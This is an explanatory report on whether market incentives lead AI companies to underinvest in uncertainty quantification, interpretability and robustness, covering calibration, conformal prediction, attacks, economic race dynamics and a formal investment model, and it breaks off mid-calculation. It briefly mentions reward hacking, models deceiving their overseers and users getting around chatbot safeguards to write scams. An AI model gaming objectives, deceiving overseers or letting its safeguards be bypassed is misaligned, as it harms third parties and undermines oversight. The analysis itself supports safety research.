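# Do commercial incentives underprovide research on uncertainty, interpretability and robustness in AI?

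## What are uncertainty quantification, interpretability and robustness, and why are they called safety research?

Uncertainty quantification, interpretability and robustness are three branches of research on machine learning, the technology behind chatbots, medical image readers and self-driving cars. Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely a model's output is to be wrong. Interpretability research tries to work out how a model reaches its outputs. Robustness research aims to build systems that keep working when conditions change or someone tries to break them. Researchers often classify all three as AI safety, and some argue that companies invest too little in them because much of the benefit goes to others. Critics answer that companies already have a reason to invest, because customers pay for products that work.

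A machine learning model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the model's internal numbers, called parameters, adjusting them until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The results can be very good. However, aircraft builders can use control theory to show that a system has an extremely low chance of failure, and modern machine learning has no equivalent, according to the overview to a series of AI safety briefs from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer can measure how often a model is right on a set of test examples, but that average does not show which answers are wrong or whether the score will hold up outside the test.

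### Uncertainty quantification

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) uses an early exchange with ChatGPT to show how uneven such systems can be. The chatbot named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish, then went back to the falcon. That error was harmless, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a dangerous one, in which a classifier gives a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that no human looks at the data again. Uncertainty quantification should prevent that failure because, even if the diagnosis were still wrong, a low confidence score would send it to a doctor.

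For this to work, the model must be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each at 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 95 are right, it is underconfident by 15 points, and people would spend time checking answers that didn't need it.

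An overall average can hide errors that cancel out. If a model states 100% confidence in half its answers and 60% in the other half, and 80% of each half are right, its average confidence matches its accuracy even though each half is off by 20 points. Researchers therefore usually group answers by confidence before comparing confidence with accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) did this for recent models on a question-answering test. Almost all the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fell in the 90–100% group, with a stated confidence of about 98% and an accuracy of about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one test condition and mildly overconfident in the other.

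Good calibration isn't enough. A model that attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which answers to check. The scores also have to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open problems in geometric analysis. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and gave each a probability of success. An audit removed 13, and the model then tried the other 87. The scores had an AUROC, a standard measure of ranking, of 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is good enough for deciding which problems to try first, but it is a weak basis for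 trusting any single answer.

The easiest place to get a confidence figure is the model's own output. For example, a program that reads handwritten zip codes gives each of the ten digits a score, and the scores sum to one. Rudner and Toner give two reasons not to take such scores at face value. First, training mainly optimizes for accurate outputs, so a score of 99.9% need not mean a better chance of being right than a score of 95%. Second, the program has no score for "none of the above", so the ten scores still sum to one even if a bug has splattered across the envelope.

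A user can ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a number, but the chatbot generates that number as text, and it may not match the probabilities inside the model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested stated confidence in 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and gave the true odds of being right.

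Developers can also estimate uncertainty by checking whether repeated answers agree. The classic method is to train several models, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. The models tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can be used as a measure of uncertainty. Training several models is expensive. A cheaper method for language models is to ask one model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer, though someone then has to decide that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. The weakness of relying on agreement is that mistakes can be shared. If every model in an ensemble gives the same wrong answer, the uncertainty will look low.

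Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, gives up on the single answer. It returns a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set will contain the correct one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe for an image classifier that takes a few lines of code:

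1. Set aside about 500 labelled images that the model never met in training.
2. For each image, compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means a bad miss.
3. Choose an error rate, say 10%. Sort the 500 scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 451, which is 501 × 0.9 rounded up. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, keep every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

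If the new image comes from the same source as the other 500, its score is equally likely to have any of the 501 possible ranks. The correct label is in the set whenever the score is among the lowest 451, and the chance of that is 451/501, just over 90%. In general, for an error rate α and n images set aside, the chance that the set contains the correct label is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

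The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model produces larger sets. If the scores are random noise, the method meets its guarantee by returning a large random set of labels. Large sets are a practical problem for language models, which choose each next word from a huge vocabulary. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025), a naive method produced sets of 847 candidates on average. A refined method cut that to 4.3, with the correct candidate in the set 89.7% of the time.

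The guarantee has two limits that matter more than set size. First, it holds only on average over all cases. A hospital tool could cover 95% of its ordinary patients and only half of the one in nine with an unusual condition, and still average 90%. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) uses classical statistics to show that no method can guarantee coverage case by case without further assumptions, unless its sets are so large that they are almost uninformative. Second, the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones (technically, that the data are exchangeable, so their order carries no information). Rudner and Toner observe that this assumption does not hold in any of their examples of settings where models are prone to fail, which is where people most want a warning.

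According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), conformal prediction usually works as a layer on top of a finished model, and some versions do not need the model's internal probabilities. A company that rents a model from someone else could therefore add it.

An uncertainty estimate can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) uses the term "construct drift" for cases where researchers compute uncertainty about one object and then use it to support claims about another. For example, the probability of the next word in a sentence is not the probability that the sentence is true. The most direct use of a sound estimate is abstention, where the model declines to answer or hands the case to a person when its uncertainty is high.

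### Interpretability

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) show an image classifier that recognises a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. If the test photographs all show boats at sea, the test score will not reveal this shortcut, and the model might not recognise a boat on a trailer. Interpretability research aims to catch such shortcuts before anyone relies on the model. It also aims to help institutions that must explain their decisions to people, such as a bank that has given a customer a low credit limit.

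Anyone who has a copy of one of these models can read every parameter in it, so Rudner and Toner think the common term "black box" is not quite right. The difficulty is connecting those millions or billions of numbers to concepts like "cat" or "creditworthy".

One way to make a model interpretable is to keep it simple enough to read. A linear model might predict a salary by multiplying age by one number and years of schooling by another, then adding the results. Anyone can look at the two numbers and see what drives the prediction. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) calls models of this kind "glass box" models. Rudner and Toner (2021) thought that using them wherever possible might be the best option. That may still be good advice for credit scoring, but nobody knows how to build a chatbot from such a simple model.

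Explanation methods for complex models give reasons for a single output, often without showing the model's real computation. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of a photograph that contributed most to the label, such as the muzzle of a German Shepherd. This is how the ocean's role in the sailboat example was discovered. But the map doesn't show what change would have produced a different label, or whether the model is accurate or fair. A chatbot's own account of its reasons can be worse. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) criticized the language models of the time for producing fluent explanations that were entirely fabricated, and different ones when asked again.

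Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as reverse engineering the mechanisms a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand, with evidence of cause and effect. In image classifiers, researchers have found early layers that respond to lines, middle layers that respond to textures, and later layers that respond to whole objects. This work requires access to the model's internals, so the developer of a closed commercial model decides who can do it.

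These three kinds of work have different customers. A lender can buy a readable model or an explanation tool today, and may need one because the law requires reasons for some decisions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists such legal requirements among the practical drawbacks of opaque models. It is harder to say who would buy a map of a chatbot's inner workings. A report that a company "invests in interpretability" could refer to any of the three.

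### Robustness

Robustness covers two superficially similar problems. The first is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions it meets in use. A self-driving car trained in San Francisco has probably never encountered snow, so it is more likely to fail in a Boston winter. A diagnostic model can fail in the same way when a hospital uses a different make of scanner. Even a stop sign can appear tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer, in which case drivers should ignore it. Amodei and colleagues add that a model's confidence often becomes unreliable along with its predictions. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings makes many mistakes on noisy ones, often with high confidence.

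Adversarial robustness means behaving as intended even when someone designs inputs to cause a failure. A malware detector fails in this way when an attacker alters a malicious file until the detector passes it. Systems that perform very well on ordinary inputs can still be vulnerable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of game-playing programs in the style of AlphaZero, which are far stronger than any human but remain highly vulnerable to opponents who search for their weaknesses. Much research on defences has assumed that an attacker makes only tiny changes to an input. Hendrycks and colleagues object that real attackers are not restricted in this way, because malware only has to get past the detector and doesn't have to resemble a harmless program.

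Adversarial attacks and distribution shift need separate treatment because the commercial incentives to address them differ. An attacker who finds a weakness will use it again and tell others. If the attack steals money or data from the company, the company has a reason to pay for a defence. If the attack turns the product against outsiders, the company has less reason to. Distribution shift happens without an attacker. Where the shift is common and easy to foresee, as with snow in Boston, a product that can't cope will lose sales, so the seller has a strong reason to fix it. The incentive is weaker for rare events. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that there are incentives to make systems partly robust, but not to prepare them for extreme events outside past experience.

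### How the three came to be called safety research

None of the documents that shaped the field sets out exactly this trio. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was about accidents, meaning harmful and unexpected results from a system that someone had designed for another purpose. It listed five problems:

- negative side effects
- reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective while defeating the purpose behind it
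- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when checking its work is expensive
- safe exploration
- robustness to distribution shift

The paper covered calibration under the last of these, because the goal was a model that performs well in new conditions and also detects when it is performing badly. It mentioned transparency and security against attackers only in a closing list of related topics.

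Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* reorganised the field under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment (steering systems towards human goals) and systemic safety. Robustness now covered deliberate attacks as well as rare events. The paper moved calibration to monitoring because a human supervisor has to know when to override a model. Interpretability still had no heading of its own, although the monitoring section called for tools to inspect models.

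CSET's briefs divided AI safety into robustness, assurance and specification (whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions), and treated interpretability as a means to assurance. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), also written for CSET, mapped the literature on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. CSET did not publish a brief on uncertainty quantification in its *Key Concepts* series until June 2024.

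So the grouping is a fairly recent convenience. The argument for calling it safety research is that all three areas deal with failures that a good average score hides, and that these failures do more damage as people delegate more decisions with less supervision. The categories may not fit well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original five problems with real cases and looked for difficulties that existing frameworks do not adequately address. A doubt that matters more for the economics is that much of this work is ordinary quality engineering. Conformal prediction was developed in statistics without AI accidents in mind. If a better calibrated model is a better product, companies should build one without extra incentives. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by directing safety research at problems that greater capability would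 worsen or that were otherwise likely to get harder.

### The claim and its two parts

They wrote that "we also cannot solely rely on economic incentives and regulation" to make competitors build safe models. This report examines a more specific claim, that companies left to the market underprovide research on uncertainty, interpretability and robustness, meaning that they invest less in it than would be best for society. The argument uses three terms from economics.

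- An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the injury to a pedestrian who neither bought nor sold the self-driving car.
- A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude anyone, such as a published method for measuring calibration.
- A spillover is the benefit that others, including competitors, draw from a company's research without paying, as when a rival copies a defence it read about in a paper.

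"Underprovided" can mean that too little research is done, or that companies don't use the research that exists. The two problems need different remedies. If good methods for producing calibrated answers exist but companies don't use them, funding another paper will change little. Requiring companies to adopt a method will achieve nothing if no method works, as may be true for parts of mechanistic interpretability.

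Adoption happens in stages. Adopting calibration, for example, involves a provider, which supplies a general model, and a downstream firm, which builds a product on that model.

1. **Published research.** Someone describes a way to measure or shrink the calibration gap.
2. **Use inside the company.** The provider measures the gap during development, and perhaps trains the model to reduce it.
3. **Use in a product.** The provider or the downstream firm shows users a confidence figure, or has the product abstain below some threshold.
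4. **Disclosure to users or regulators.** The provider reports the gap, for instance in a system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a model at release.

A company can use a method for years without publishing it, so a count of papers leaves out some of what companies do. A provider can also publish a calibration chart in a system card without ever showing chatbot users a confidence figure.

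## Why might companies invest too little in these three areas?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why companies might invest too little in AI safety by describing a well-functioning market and then listing how AI departs from it. All three authors were at OpenAI when they wrote it. If buyers know how safe a product is, they refuse to buy an unsafe one, or pay less for it. A company that sells one anyway damages its reputation and risks lawsuits and new regulation. When the market functions well and both sides know how much harm to expect, the company should invest the right amount in safety.

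Real markets fall short of this, so companies usually get their incentives from market forces, liability law and regulation. Askell and colleagues think these incentives also apply to AI companies, but more weakly.

Suppose a fix would cost a company $2 million and prevent $5 million of harm, $1 million of it to its customers and $4 million to other people. Society would gain $3 million. But even fully informed customers would pay at most $1 million more for the safer product, so the company would lose at least $1 million by fixing it. If courts made the company pay for half of the harm to other people, the fix would save it another $2 million and become worth doing.

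Four premises support the claim that AI has a large gap of this kind: harm falls on third parties, buyers cannot judge safety before they buy, competitors benefit from a company's research, and companies lose market share when they delay. None of these premises applies equally to all three research areas.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Askell and colleagues expect AI to cause many externalities, which here are harms to people other than the buyer or seller. They illustrate the idea with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault, since a car that stops too late can hit a pedestrian. Similarly, when courts buy software to assess defendants before trial, its biases are more likely to hurt the defendants than the courts.

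*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence that more than 100 experts helped to guide, makes the same point under the heading "Market failures". Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the potential harm from AI falls on third parties. In the report's example, someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, and the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the cost of developing the product. The report concludes that companies may therefore have too little incentive to invest in research that would reduce harm.

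Liability law could make the company bear some of these costs, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing law will. A victim may not be able to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that deployed it and the user. A lawsuit also can't make a company pay more than it has, so Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than they could pay.

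How far this applies depends on who gets hurt when a system fails. Failures under common kinds of distribution shift mostly hurt the buyer, and so reduce the maker's sales. Self-driving cars are a mixed case, because a car that fails in snow endangers both its passengers and everyone else on the road.

The argument that companies invest too little is strongest for attacks that use a product to harm outsiders. If a paying customer gets around a chatbot's safeguards to write a scam, the customer is satisfied and a stranger bears the loss. Askell and colleagues discuss a similar problem with facial recognition. A developer might prefer a system that nobody could use to suppress political speech, but without liability or regulation, the safeguards may cost more than they bring in. Microsoft called for regulation for this reason.

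A confident wrong answer usually hurts the user first, as when a programmer wastes a day on a faulty fix. That gives the provider some reason to improve its uncertainty estimates, but less reason when an institution buys the tool and the errors hurt the people the institution makes decisions about.

Interpretability prevents harm indirectly, by helping people find failures. A developer who uses it to learn why a model writes bad code keeps most of the benefit. But using it to check whether a model is deceiving its overseers may protect a great many people who will never pay for the check.

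However, Askell and colleagues note that companies have some reason, though perhaps not enough, to prevent disasters that would also hurt them or their customers.

### What buyers can see before they pay

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which consumers cannot evaluate for themselves. Waiting to see which products cause accidents leaves everyone vulnerable, and it does not help if the first accident is irreversible. The company may not know how safe its product is either. An overconfident company will invest too little in safety even if it wants its product to be safe.

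According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, a firm that pays for safety teams, ethics boards and attack testing cannot charge more for them, and even investors who believe responsible AI is good business have no way to assess it. The paper also cites surveys by Bain and IBM suggesting that firms investing in responsible AI can adopt AI faster, so the investment may bring some return even without higher prices.

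Buyers can see failures from ordinary distribution shift more easily than failures from rare events or attacks. A hospital can try a diagnostic model on its own scanners for a month and count the mistakes. The same trial would reveal very little about rare events, and almost nothing about attacks, because nobody would be attacking the system at the time.

Calibration is harder to judge than accuracy because no single answer reveals it. A model might state 90% confidence but be right only 80% of the time. A customer who checks ten answers should expect eight right from this model and nine from a well-calibrated one, a difference that could easily be luck. Over 100 answers, a well-calibrated model would typically get between 87 and 93 right, so a score of 80 would be a clear sign of overconfidence. A bank can check 100 answers, but most chatbot users never will.

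Even a customer who tracks how often each product is right may prefer the overconfident one. Suppose two chatbots face the same 100 questions. The first answers all of them, getting 80 right and 20 wrong. The second abstains on 25, gets 70 right and gets 5 wrong. The first ranks higher by correct answers, but along with its 10 extra right answers it gives 15 extra wrong ones. The second is therefore the better product whenever a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

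In medicine, wrong answers usually do enough harm that customers have reason to prefer a chatbot that admits uncertainty. In casual use they may not, and that chatbot will look worse than a confident rival. This isn't always a market failure, because users may be right to want a chatbot that always answers if wrong answers do them very little harm. Companies invest too little when wrong answers do harm that customers overlook or pass on to somebody else.

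Companies also have reasons to avoid looking for flaws in their own models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that economic incentives may keep companies from thoroughly researching or publicising findings that could hurt sales or bring tougher regulation. Examples include a chart showing that a model is overconfident and a list of successful attacks on it.

For interpretability, the problem is partly circular. Askell and colleagues say that buyers, companies and regulators know so little about the risks partly because neural networks are hard to understand. Better interpretability could provide the missing knowledge, but buyers who cannot yet tell a safe model from an unsafe one cannot reward the company that pays for the research.

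### Research that competitors can copy

Askell and colleagues say that one advantage of entering a market late is the chance to free-ride on a front-runner's research. A company that expects its rivals to free-ride has less reason to go first.

Spillovers alone don't show that safety gets too small a share of research investment, because they affect every kind of research, including research that makes models more capable. Safety research would also have to spill over more than the rest. One reason it might is that part of its value lies in convincing other people. A company can keep a training recipe secret and still profit from the better model, but it can't reassure a regulator with a secret method of measuring calibration.

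The three areas also differ in how much competitors can copy. Robustness to new environments often depends on data, such as a carmaker's recordings of its own cars in snow, which rivals don't get by reading its paper. Mechanistic interpretability is easier to copy, since a technique for finding concepts inside one company's network may also work on another's. In uncertainty quantification, much of the research is already public. Conformal prediction has been publicly available since the 1990s, so fear of helping competitors can't explain why a company might not use it.

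A company's customers can also benefit from its safety work without fully paying for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds in a formal model that an upstream provider may underinvest for this reason, while competition generally leads downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit.

A company sometimes gains by giving its research away. If an accident at one company would bring strict regulation on the whole industry, its competitors have a reason to share their safety methods with it. Askell and colleagues list large shared losses as one of five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety.

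### The cost of delay

Askell and colleagues explain how a race can reduce spending on safety even when every company would prefer safer products. When one company speeds up by moving money from safety to development, its rivals become less likely to finish first, so they cut their own safety spending to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the same positions, but with riskier products. The cuts could continue until winning the race was barely worth it. This is a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

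Drug companies also profit from being first to market, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of safety failures. If so, the argument about delay depends on the argument about third parties, because speed is most dangerous when others bear the cost of accidents.

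Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that governments may face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking precautions. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), points to economic theory and studies of other industries suggesting that firms in highly competitive markets underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, serving another customer is cheap and a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. All three conditions hold for general-purpose AI. Start-ups probably take even fewer precautions against extreme risks because they are also struggling to survive, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

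The evidence for this premise is indirect. The 2025 edition acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that the damage to trust from releasing a risky model might outweigh the pressure to hurry in the long run. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also names reputation as a motive, since a good safety record probably helps attract talent and customers. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may not be much of an advantage in AI, and that some researchers think late entrants often do better. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, and they assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not find this plausible.

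Work in the three areas delays a release by different amounts. Adding conformal prediction to a finished classifier is quick. Testing a model against attackers has no natural end, so there is always a case for stopping a week earlier. Interpretability would cause the longest delay if a company had to explain a model fully before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that the available techniques require major simplifying assumptions. Companies can study a model's internals without delaying its release, but then the research can't prevent a bad release.

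Research on robustness to ordinary distribution shift, by contrast, brings a product's release closer. A delivery robot that works only in the laboratory can't go on sale until research makes it work outdoors.

### The case that companies will do the work anyway

That last point is central to the best-developed opposing view. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, asked which kinds of AI research would help to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, rated ten areas on their helpfulness, their educational value and how neglected they were in 2015, in 2020 and, as a forecast, in 2030. These are his neglect scores for five of them:

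| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changing environments | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Preference learning (modelling what people want) | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |

Critch argued that robustness to changing environments had never been particularly neglected in the history of automation and probably never would be, because "myopic commercial incentives push so strongly in favor of progress on it". Technology companies can't roll out products without it. He made a partial exception for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Robustness had been somewhat neglected there, and he attributed the improvement since 2015 partly to the growth of AI safety as a field, rather than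 to commercial pressure alone.

Critch thought interpretability was fairly neglected in 2020 relative to its value, but he expected companies to find over the next decade that they could develop products faster if their engineers understood the systems they were building. For many companies, he wrote, interpretability would be "a crucial bottleneck for advancing their product development". He added that these would not be his favourite applications, and that he might lose enthusiasm for the field if commercial or military aims came to dominate it. Companies could therefore fund a lot of interpretability research but not the kind that would reveal a danger to the public.

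Critch called his scores "entirely subjective" and said that he had given essentially no weight to other researchers' judgement. He measured neglect by comparing an area's technical progress with how much he thought it needed. A low neglect score could therefore mean that companies were investing heavily, or that he didn't think the area needed much progress. He rated robustness to changing environments 1/10 for helpfulness to his goal, compared with 8/10 for interpretability. He didn't score adversarial robustness or uncertainty quantification separately, although several of the papers he recommended under robustness are about using a model's confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs.

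Critch also did not have a general faith in markets. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he said the most likely source of extinction risk was externalities from many AI systems and their owners competing in ways that industry incentives do not cover. He accepted the premise about third parties but thought it applied mainly to other problems.

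In the discussion under Critch's post, Paul Christiano, lead author of an influential 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences, suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a product once its reliability reaches some level X. In that case, better research brings the release forward but leaves the released product's reliability at X. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for instance by releasing when the sum of reliability and speed reaches some level Y. Research that makes reliability easier to achieve would then also make the released product more reliable. Critch confirmed that he was assuming the first rule, because he thought reliability mattered so much in real decisions that he could treat it as the only factor.

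If Critch is right about that, it matters who sets X. Customers will insist on a level of reliability that protects them, but they have less reason to insist on one that protects strangers. X could therefore be too low for society even though companies work hard to reach it, so research can be underprovided even in an area that attracts plenty of commercial investment.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his Alignment Newsletter, understood Critch to believe that existing incentives for robustness were strong enough that people mostly didn't have to worry about it, whereas governance would be much harder. Shah disagreed with at least that ranking, but said they might agree about how strong the incentives were. Another commenter, Nisan, objected more broadly that a product could pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits but still be dangerous, so alignment needed special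 effort that the free market might not provide. The same could be true of a rare robustness failure that neither reviewers nor customers have seen before.

Strong incentives don't guarantee results. After *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks co-wrote a post on research priorities that cited Tesla, which was trying to make its cars more robust with petabytes of driving data but had not solved the problem. According to the post, adversarial robustness was well known in the machine learning community, but researchers had found no affordable way to achieve it by scaling up existing methods. Some problems in these areas are hard, so the fact that they remain unsolved is only weak evidence of underinvestment.

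Critch's argument is convincing for the common kinds of distribution shift, where the customer notices the failure and the seller loses the sale. It is plausible for interpretability tools that help engineers fix products. It does not apply to attacks that use a product against outsiders, because preventing them may bring the seller no extra revenue.

### Who makes the claim about these three areas?

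Claims of underprovision are much more often about AI safety in general than about these three areas by name. Askell and colleagues make the claim about "responsible development", which includes safety, security and effects on society. Bengio and colleagues make it about reducing risk, and in the same chapter they discuss interpretability as a gap in scientific understanding rather than as a market failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more public and private money for safety research on the grounds that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. That comparison alone doesn't show that safety research gets too little money, since there is no reason why the right amounts should be equal.

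*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) is about the robustness of institutions, specifically whether companies and governments could coordinate in a crisis. Its section "Why robustness is undersupplied" describes this robustness as a public good whose benefits are widely shared while a few organisations bear the costs. The paper is not evidence about whether models can withstand attacks or unfamiliar conditions.

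The 2021 argument by Hendrycks and his colleagues about extreme events concerns only robustness. In 2020, Critch considered interpretability fairly neglected but expected commercial demand to close most of the gap, and he thought robustness to changing environments was unlikely to be neglected. None of these researchers singles out uncertainty quantification as underprovided by markets. The case for including it has to rest mainly on the premises that buyers rarely check calibration and may prefer products whose answers sound confident.

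## What do economic models predict about safety investment?

Economic models put the arguments about underprovision into equations, which makes it easier to see which assumption produces which prediction. In some models, competition leads companies to spend more on safety than is good for the industry's profits, while in others it can lead them to take no precautions at all. Most of the difference comes from what the models assume will happen to a company that does more safety work than its rivals.

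### One provider and several competing firms

Tsoy models a provider that rents out a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The chatbot makes an agency cheaper to run, but it sometimes has an accident, such as giving a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which costs the agency money or reputation. Safety training on more data makes accidents rarer. The game has four stages:

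1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone foresees the later stages, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last one. A firm's cost of producing one unit is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

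where:

- k is the number of safety-training examples that the firm collects.
- n is the number that the provider collects, plus one to represent the model's baseline safety.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data transfer to the firm's task. At ρ = 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's own.
- a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model.
- b is the extra cost per unit, mostly from accidents, when nobody does any safety training.
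- β measures how fast that extra cost falls as data grow. At β = 1, doubling the data halves it.

A firm keeps collecting until the next example would save it less than the example costs. That happens when the total, k + n^ρ, reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the firm's cost per example, and A is the profit it loses per unit increase in its production cost. The firm therefore collects k_m − n^ρ examples, or none if the provider has already supplied more than k_m. At β = 1 the formula is a square root, so doubling the cost of accidents raises investment by about 41%.

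Competition affects investment through A. Let m be the number of firms, Q a firm's output with a perfectly trained model, and γ the substitutability of their products, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then

A = 2Q(2 + γ(m − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

With five firms and γ = 0.5, A is about 1.17Q. If an agency cuts its unit cost by one cent, its profit rises by about 1.17 cents for every unit of Q. Some of that gain comes from customers it takes from the other four agencies, whose profits fall by about 0.67 cents in total, so the industry gains only 0.5 cents. Because the agency ignores its rivals' losses, it invests more than the amount that would maximise the industry's combined profit. At β = 1, it invests √(1.17/0.5) ≈ 1.53 times that amount.

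That may not be too much for society, because customers benefit from cheaper products. Tsoy's "market welfare" adds their benefit to industry profit. By this measure, the one-cent saving is worth 1.25 cents per unit of Q, and the firms invest about 3% less than the best level. If γ rises to 0.8, customers switch more easily and a firm gains more by undercutting its rivals, so the firms invest about 9% more than the best level. With five firms, investment goes from too little to too much at a γ of about 0.59.

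More competitors leave each firm with fewer sales, and therefore less to gain from reducing accidents, so these results don't mean that adding competitors makes products safer. At γ = 0.5 and β = 1, each firm in a five-firm market invests about 17% less than one in a two-firm market.

The provider underinvests for a different reason. It benefits from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and has bargaining power φ = 0.5, so it receives half of what its work saves the firms. It will then spend a dollar on safety data only if the firms save at least two dollars. If everyone coordinated, it would keep spending until an extra dollar saved only one dollar. With ρ = 0.5, and while the firms also invest, the provider therefore collects a quarter as much data as it would under coordination. In general, this fraction is φ^(1/(1−ρ)). Fees that rise with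 use make the shortfall worse, since they also discourage firms from using the model. With five firms and γ = 0.5, such fees reduce the fraction to about 18%.

To illustrate this shortfall, suppose collecting an example costs the provider $1 and a firm $40, there are five firms, and k_m is 500. With coordination, the provider would collect 10,000 examples, worth 100 to each firm, and each firm would add 400 of its own. With bargaining, the provider would collect 2,500, worth 50 to each firm, and each firm would add 450. The products are equally safe because both totals are 500, but the industry spends about $92,500 with bargaining instead of $90,000.

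Products become less safe if the firms rely entirely on the provider. This can happen when the provider serves many firms, because a single dataset then helps all of them and the provider may collect so much data that the firms collect none of their own. With five firms, γ = 0.8 and the same values of β, φ and ρ, the provider collects about 70% of the amount that would maximise market welfare. Total safety investment, measured as the equivalent number of firms' own examples, is then about 16% too low.

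### What Tsoy's model leaves out

The model covers frequent, fairly small errors and excludes catastrophic risk. It also assumes that AI gives firms only a modest cost advantage, so that no firm can use it to drive the others out of business.

Market welfare omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that the harm to consumers is as large as the firms' own accident cost b, that firms don't compensate them for it, and that enough training could remove it. With five firms and β = 1, the formulas then give:

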